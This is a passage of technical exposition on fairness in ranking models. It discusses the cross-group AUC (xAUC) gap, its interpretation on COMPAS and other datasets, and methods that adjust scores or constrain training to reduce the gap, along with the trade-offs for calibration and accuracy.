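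Equalizing false positive rates instead would leave the opposite gap, AUCᵃ − AUCᵇ. The two adjustments therefore agree only if the score has the same AUC within each group.

### The case for calling a gap unfair

Concluding that a gap is unfair requires several premises beyond this algebra, and people who accept the same figures can disagree about those premises.

xAUC is relevant to fairness only if the order of scores affects what people receive. Kallus and Zhou note that if a benefit rises with the score, xAUC(a,b) is the chance that someone in group a with Y = 1 gets more of it than someone in group b with Y = 0. This interpretation fits a waiting list or a scale of interest rates better than a single cut-off, where many wrongly ordered pairs fall on the same side and receive the same treatment.

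The xAUC gap also matters only when both groups are ranked on one list. The xAUC applies the same thresholds to everyone, and Kallus and Zhou say this is usual where the law restricts treating groups differently. If an agency ranked each group separately and gave each its own budget, cross-group errors would have no effect.

Another premise is that the outcome should determine who has the stronger claim to the benefit, so a person who will not reoffend should rank above one who will. The recorded outcome must also be accurate, which is doubtful when arrest is used as the record of reoffending.

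The most contested premise is what Kallus and Zhou call "equipoise", the assumption that people with the same outcome should face similar risks of misranking, however common that outcome is in their group. They acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating a gap as a problem depends on this assumption. In the two-score example, half of group b's members with Y = 0 have the high score, compared with a fifth of group a's. Under equipoise, that is an unfair advantage for group b. A defender of calibration would reply that nobody could have told these people apart from the others who scored 0.8, most of whom had Y = 1, and that people with equal risks received equal scores.

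Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness for yes-or-no decisions. If that argument is right, it also weakens the case that an xAUC gap is unfair, because one of the gap's two parts is an average difference in false positive rates.

An unbiased score can still have unequal effects. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and argues that the harm a score does depends on how and where people use it.

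### The NeurIPS reviewers' disagreement

The reviewers of Kallus and Zhou's paper disagreed about how to interpret an xAUC gap. Reviewer 3 objected that even the best possible predictor could have a large gap, while a score that consistently misjudged one group's risk could have none. The two-score example illustrates the first point if 0.2 and 0.8 are the most accurate predictions that the features allow. It can also illustrate the second, because lowering a randomly chosen 31 per cent or so of group b's high scores to 0.2 would close the gap, even though those people would still have an 80 per cent chance of Y = 1.

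Reviewer 3 also pointed to an established test for bias, which fits a curve relating scores to outcomes in each group and treats a difference in slope or intercept as evidence of bias. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp had applied this test to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal probation officers use. They found that a given score corresponded to essentially the same probability of a new arrest for black and white offenders. But black offenders had higher average scores, so the researchers warned that some uses could have unequal effects.

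Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, applied this test to ProPublica's data on 5,278 black and white defendants. After adjusting for age and sex, black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times those of white defendants. Adding the COMPAS score to the model reduced this ratio to 1.09, which was not significantly different from 1. The slope didn't differ significantly by race either. They concluded there was no evidence of racial bias.

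The Low labels in the same data have an xAUC gap of −0.21. This does not conflict with the regression test's result, because that test compares people with the same score, while the xAUC compares people with known outcomes.

A rough calculation suggests that base rates could account for the whole xAUC gap in Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS model. The calculation assumes that the scores' log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are normally distributed with equal variances. Under these assumptions, if a calibrated score is equally accurate in both groups, the groups' log-odds differ by a constant that depends only on the base rates. About 61 per cent of white defendants and 51 per cent of non-white defendants had no new arrest. At the model's average within-group accuracy, those rates imply xAUCs of about 0.59 and 0.82, a gap of −0.23. The observed gap of −0.209 is within one standard error of that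 prediction. If group a contained only black defendants, of whom 48 per cent had no new arrest, the predicted gap would be about −0.30.

This supports Reviewer 3's statistical point that the COMPAS gap is no larger than we would expect from a calibrated score. The gap could still be harmful, because the base rates come from arrest records and the ranking can disadvantage black defendants who do not reoffend.

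Reviewer 2 thought it unreasonable to expect Kallus and Zhou to say when a smaller gap is worth a loss of accuracy, because the answer depends heavily on context and more on sociology, political science and philosophy than on machine learning. The reviewer also valued the xAUC for applying separation, an established idea, to rankings. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper. The meta-reviewer considered the problem with unequal base rates a potential but not fatal weakness, and noted that Kallus and Zhou had not claimed that their measure was better than others.

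Kallus and Zhou describe the xAUC as a tool for diagnosing potential problems and doubt that adjusting scores to remove a gap is always appropriate. Diagnosis is a defensible use, but a gap of zero is a poor benchmark when base rates differ. An auditor would learn more about whether the model is at fault by comparing the observed gap with the gap a calibrated score would produce.

### Fair scores and fair rankings

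In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) distinguish the fairness of a score from the fairness of a ranking based on it. In their view, a fair risk score is about equally informative for every group, with similar calibration and within-group accuracy. They reject separation as a standard because it conflicts with calibration and can penalize a model that captures everyone's true risk.

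They nevertheless argue that ranking people directly by a fair score is likely to be unfair. They propose testing a ranking by whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the people with Y = 1 at every cut-off. In their illustration, the two groups have base rates of two-thirds and one-third, the score equals each person's true risk, and the ROC curves are identical. One group or the other is still heavily over- or under-represented at different cut-offs. Adjusting the score could produce a fairer ranking, but the adjusted numbers would no longer be accurate estimates of risk.

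A ranking with a zero xAUC gap can also fail this test. In the example where the model predicts group a perfectly, suppose each group has 100 members and there are 50 places. Group a gets all 50, although group b contains 30 of the 80 people with Y = 1.

Petersen and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a model that predicts depression from national registry data. Its within-group AUC ranged from 0.6 to 0.75. The model tended to give more extreme scores to groups for which it was more accurate, so their members were selected earlier than members of other groups.

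## Changing scores to close the gap

An agency that finds an xAUC gap can leave the score alone, adjust it afterwards or train a different model. Kallus and Zhou have doubts about adjustment because of the impossibility results for fair classification. They also cite researchers who prefer unadjusted, calibrated scores because these give the decision-maker the most information. They include their own adjustment method in an appendix to show how much equalizing the xAUCs would distort the scores.

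### Moving one group's scores along a curve

The method leaves one group's scores as they are and passes the other group's through a logistic curve:

h(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αr + β)))

r is the original score. The curve rises with r for any positive α, so it preserves the ranking within the adjusted group and can change only comparisons between the groups. Kallus and Zhou set β to −2 and search for the α between 0 and 5 that makes the gap smallest.

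| Dataset | Original xAUC gap | Adjusted xAUC(a,b) | Adjusted xAUC(b,a) | Original overall AUC | Adjusted overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.209 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| Framingham | +0.058 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| German credit | −0.094 | 0.753 | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Adult | −0.079 | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.902 |

The gap nearly disappears in all four datasets, and the overall AUC falls only slightly. The largest drop, 0.019, is on German credit, where the original gap was not clearly different from zero.

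The overall AUC barely moves because better ranking of one kind of cross-group pair offsets worse ranking of the other. In COMPAS pairs of a black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who did, the original scores rated the black defendant at least as risky 40 per cent of the time. The adjustment cuts that to 28 per cent. But in pairs of a white defendant who did not reoffend and a black defendant who did, the white defendant is now rated at least as risky 28 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. Weighting these changes by each kind of pair's share of all pairs gives a loss in overall AUC of about 0.005, less than the 0.013 in the table.

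### What happens to the meaning of a score

On COMPAS the best α is 4.70, which raises a black defendant's score of 0.50 to 0.59 and leaves a white defendant's score of 0.50 unchanged. If a court released everyone with an adjusted score of at least 0.59, black defendants would need an original score of 0.50 and white defendants one of 0.59. That may count as disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. Kallus and Zhou warn that, depending on the setting, there may be strong barriers to using such an adjustment.

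The adjustment also generally destroys calibration. Suppose the original score was calibrated, so that half of the black defendants who scored 0.50 had no new arrest. The adjustment raises their score to 0.59, but still only half of them had no new arrest, compared with 59 per cent of white defendants at 0.59. A judge who reads the score as the probability of no new arrest would underestimate the black defendants' risk. Kallus and Zhou do not report calibration after the adjustment, so the size of this error is unknown.

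Recalibrating the adjusted scores within each group would bring the gap back. The curve keeps everyone in order and merges no scores, so recalibration would change 0.59 back to 0.50 and return every other score to its original value. An agency that uses this kind of adjustment therefore has to choose between calibrated scores and a smaller gap.

In Framingham the curve works in the other direction. The best α is 3.20, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.40. Kallus and Zhou say they transform group a, which here is men, so a man with an estimated 50 per cent risk of heart disease would appear to have a 40 per cent risk. This might be acceptable for ranking people for scarce places in a prevention programme, but it would be a poor basis for telling the man about his health. A clinic could avoid the conflict by using the original score for advice and the adjusted one only for ranking.

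### Many orderings have no gap

Cui, Pan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* that adjusting the scores can always bring the gap close to zero on the data used for the adjustment. Their proof uses a crude construction that inserts all of group b into the ranked list of group a as a single block. xAUC(a,b) is then the share of a's members with Y = 1 who are above the block, and xAUC(b,a) is the share of a's members with Y = 0 who are below it. Moving the block down the list raises xAUC(a,b) and lowers xAUC(b,a), so at some point they are almost equal.

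The resulting list has almost no gap, but it is a bad ranking. If group a's AUC is 0.737, as on COMPAS, and its scores follow bell curves with equal spread, both xAUCs would be about 0.67. The logistic curve gave about 0.72.

Cui and colleagues make the same point with nine people whose original ranking has a gap of 0.75. They show two ways of merging the groups that reduce the gap to zero without changing the order within either group. One orders 10 of 18 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.56, and the other orders 15 correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Someone who looked only at the gap would have no reason to prefer the second ranking.

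Their method, xOrder, therefore searches for the merged list with the highest value of

AUC − λ · |ΔxAUC|

The number λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a smaller gap. The within-group AUCs stay constant, so the search involves only the two xAUCs and the difference between them.

### How xOrder finds a list

xOrder treats each possible merged list as a path through a grid. The path starts in a corner where the list is empty. A step along one axis adds the next-highest person from group a, and a step along the other adds the next-highest person from group b. The path ends in the opposite corner, when everyone is on the list. Two groups of 100 people have about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such paths, far too many to check individually.

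Dynamic programming avoids this by building long lists out of good short ones. Each point (i, j) on the grid stands for a list of the top i people from a and the top j from b. The last person added comes from either a or b, so the list is either the stored list at (i − 1, j) plus a's next person or the stored list at (i, j − 1) plus b's next person. xOrder keeps whichever has the higher value. The amount of computation grows with the product of the two group sizes.

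The value of an unfinished list depends on the pairs whose order is already certain. When the algorithm adds someone from a with Y = 1, every member of b with Y = 0 who is not yet on the list will rank below that person, so the algorithm can immediately count all of those pairs as correct.

With λ = 0, this procedure finds the list with the highest possible AUC, because each step adds a fixed number of correct pairs. With a very large λ, the gap on the training data is at most 1/n, where n is the number of people with Y = 1 in the group with fewer of them. For COMPAS, this bound is about 0.001. For values of λ in between, Cui and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum. The penalty uses the absolute size of the gap, so the algorithm may discard a list that is unbalanced halfway through but would have been balanced at the end.

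The search uses known outcomes, which an agency does not have for new people, so xOrder converts the merged list into a rule for changing scores. It leaves group a's scores alone and spaces group b's members evenly between their neighbours from a. If two people from b fall between two people from a who scored 0.8 and 0.5, they get 0.7 and 0.6. For a new person from b, xOrder sets the score in proportion to where the original score falls between training scores from b. For example, if training scores of 0.8 and 0.5 became 0.7 and 0.4, a new score of 0.6 becomes 0.5.

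xOrder also produces a rising curve for one group's scores, so it has the same problems with calibration and disparate treatment. The curve's shape is much less restricted than that of a logistic function. xOrder's advantage is that it searches for the most accurate way to reach a given gap.

### Where the logistic curve failed

Cui and colleagues compared the two adjustments on COMPAS, Adult, Framingham and two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. They trained on 70 per cent of each dataset, tested on the rest and averaged the results over ten repetitions. With linear models, both methods brought the gap close to zero on almost all the datasets, and xOrder's AUC was usually equal to or higher than the other method's.

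The logistic curve reduced the gap less than xOrder did on COMPAS and Adult when used with RankBoost. RankBoost's scores had clearly different distributions in the training and test data, so a curve that equalized the xAUCs on the training data did not equalize them on the test data. Cui and colleagues guess that xOrder coped better because it is more flexible. This explanation is unconvincing because flexible methods often fit their training data too closely, and xOrder's own rule for new people assumes that the score distribution stays the same.

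Their follow-up, *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023), looks at the cross-ROC curves as well as the areas under them. For a linear model on COMPAS, the two xAUCs started at 0.790 and 0.578. The logistic adjustment reduced the gap to 0.03, but the two curves still had visibly different shapes, so error rates differed at many thresholds. The curves were closer together after xOrder.

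The 2023 paper also extends xOrder to more than two groups, measuring unfairness by the largest gap between any two of them. With three groups there may be no single most advantaged group, because group a can have an advantage over b, b over c, and c over a. A full search over three groups needs a three-dimensional grid, which soon becomes too slow. Cui and colleagues instead merge two groups into one list, then merge the third group into that list. On a larger eICU dataset of 127,564 records, with five and ten age groups, this shortcut left smaller gaps than the other methods they tried. In a separate test with two racial groups, learning the adjustment from 2,000 records worked about as well as using all of them.

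FairPOT, the 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, also adjusts one group's scores after training. It moves only a share of the disadvantaged group's scores, starting with the highest, towards the other group's distribution. The user sets that share to balance a smaller gap against a higher overall AUC.

### Building the comparison into training

All these adjustments require the agency to know a person's group whenever it calculates a score. Google could not do this in a large recommender system, because it knew the group of only a small percentage of items. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) changed the model's training instead. They were concerned about a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2 per cent of the items.

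To get unbiased comparisons, they showed some users two randomly chosen relevant items in the second and third positions, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. For each pair, they calculated a margin, the model's score for the clicked item minus its score for the other item. They then added a penalty to the training objective equal to the absolute correlation between this margin and the clicked item's group. The penalty is zero when the margin has no linear relationship with the group.

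Before the change, the model was 35.6 per cent more accurate at ranking a clicked item above an unclicked one from the other group when the clicked item came from outside the subgroup. The penalty reduced this advantage to 2.6 per cent, partly by lowering accuracy for items outside the subgroup. Differences in within-group accuracy hardly changed, and overall user engagement was about the same in most live tests.

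The penalty worsened calibration here too. The original model had ranked subgroup items above others about as often as users preferred them, but the new model did so more often than users' clicks justified. Beutel and colleagues considered this a reasonable trade-off because it helped users who wanted subgroup items to find them. That argument is easier to make for recommendations than for a defendant's risk score, which someone may read as a probability.

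A correlation is only a stand-in for the xAUC gap, because it depends on the size of score differences as well as their direction. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020) constrain the gap more directly by maximizing the AUC while keeping the gap at or below a set amount, such as 0.01. Training works like a game in which one player improves the model and the other puts more weight on any constraint the model violates.

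They compared this approach with the logistic curve and the correlation penalty. Each cell in the table gives the AUC on test data, with the size of the xAUC gap in parentheses.

| Task | Groups | No fairness method | Logistic curve | Correlation penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ranking | Two artificial groups | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | With and without the word "gay" | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.96 (0.01) |
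| Search for experts | Women and men | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.45 (0.65) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.54 (0.10) |

In the simulated data, the constraint nearly eliminates the gap but lowers AUC by 0.06, while the logistic curve lowers AUC by only 0.01 but leaves a gap of 0.12. Which is better depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a smaller gap. On the Wikipedia comments, reweighting the training data to balance toxic and harmless comments in each group was simpler than either kind of special training and did as well, with an AUC of 0.97 and a gap of 0.01.

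In the expert search task, the unconstrained model used gender as a strong predictor of expertise and often ranked women above men, although its overall AUC was barely better than chance. Adjusting one group's scores along a curve left most of the gap. Retraining the model with a constraint on the gap removed most of it and slightly raised the AUC. The constraint allowed a gap of only 0.01 in training, but the gap on test data was ten times as large. The dataset has only 48 search topics, so the model had little data to learn from.

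The constrained method can also produce a random mixture of several scoring functions. Kallus and Zhou object to another fair-ranking method because it chooses rankings at random, and the same objection applies here. Two identical defendants could get different scores because they were randomly assigned different functions.

### Constraining the curve instead of the area

Even a method that eliminates the gap can leave large differences between groups at the threshold an agency uses. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, give the example of a bank that wants to lend only to people with a low chance of default. People who default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. The distributions for people who repay differ, but a random repayer from either group is equally likely to outrank a random defaulter, so the xAUC gap is zero.

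At a cut-off of 0.85, however, the bank rejects 30 per cent of the people who would repay in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The two rates are equal only at a cut-off of 0.72, where the bank would accept about a quarter of the people who default. It may be unable to afford that. Equal areas guarantee only that the curves cross somewhere, which may be at a cut-off nobody would use.

Vogel and colleagues propose constraining the ROC curves at selected points. The user chooses a range of thresholds and penalizes differences between the groups' score distributions at a few points within it, separately for each outcome. If the curves are smooth enough and the points are close together, small differences at the points guarantee small differences across the gaps between them. This amounts to requiring equalized odds over the chosen range. Requiring equalized odds at every threshold would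 be separation, which they say will often ruin the ranking.

They tested the idea with small neural networks. On Adult, with women and men as the groups, the unconstrained score was much more likely to rank a low-earning man above a high-earning woman than a low-earning woman above a high-earning man. Constraining the xAUC gap made these two errors equally likely but introduced a small bias against men among the top scores. Constraints at one-eighth and one-quarter of the way down the score distributions almost completely aligned the groups throughout the top quarter, but noticeably reduced AUC.

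On COMPAS, Kallus and Zhou constrained a related measure, the chance that a non-reoffender from each group is mistakenly ranked as riskier than a reoffender from either group. Equalizing this chance across groups still left slightly more errors for black defendants in the riskiest quarter of scores, where a court might deny bail. Constraining the curve removed that difference too, with little effect on the AUC. For an agency that knows roughly where its cut-off will be, constraining the curve is better than aiming for a zero xAUC gap.

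### Side effects in clinical models

Separation makes the xAUC gap zero in theory, so penalizing violations of equalized odds might shrink the gap in practice. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested six kinds of fairness penalty on 25 combinations of medical database, clinical outcome and patient grouping. Each penalty targeted differences between groups in the distribution of predictions, either among all patients or among patients with the same outcome. The researchers strengthened each penalty in steps and measured accuracy, calibration and a version of the xAUC that compares each group with all the others.

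The penalties almost always made the models less accurate within groups on several measures, and their effects on fairness in ranking and calibration varied. A partial move towards equalized odds therefore does not guarantee a smaller xAUC gap, so developers have to measure the gap again after training.

Pfohl and colleagues also doubt that such methods can correct health disparities on their own. The fairness criteria use only predictions, outcomes and group labels, which don't show why the groups' outcomes differ or whether the treatment that follows a high score will help.
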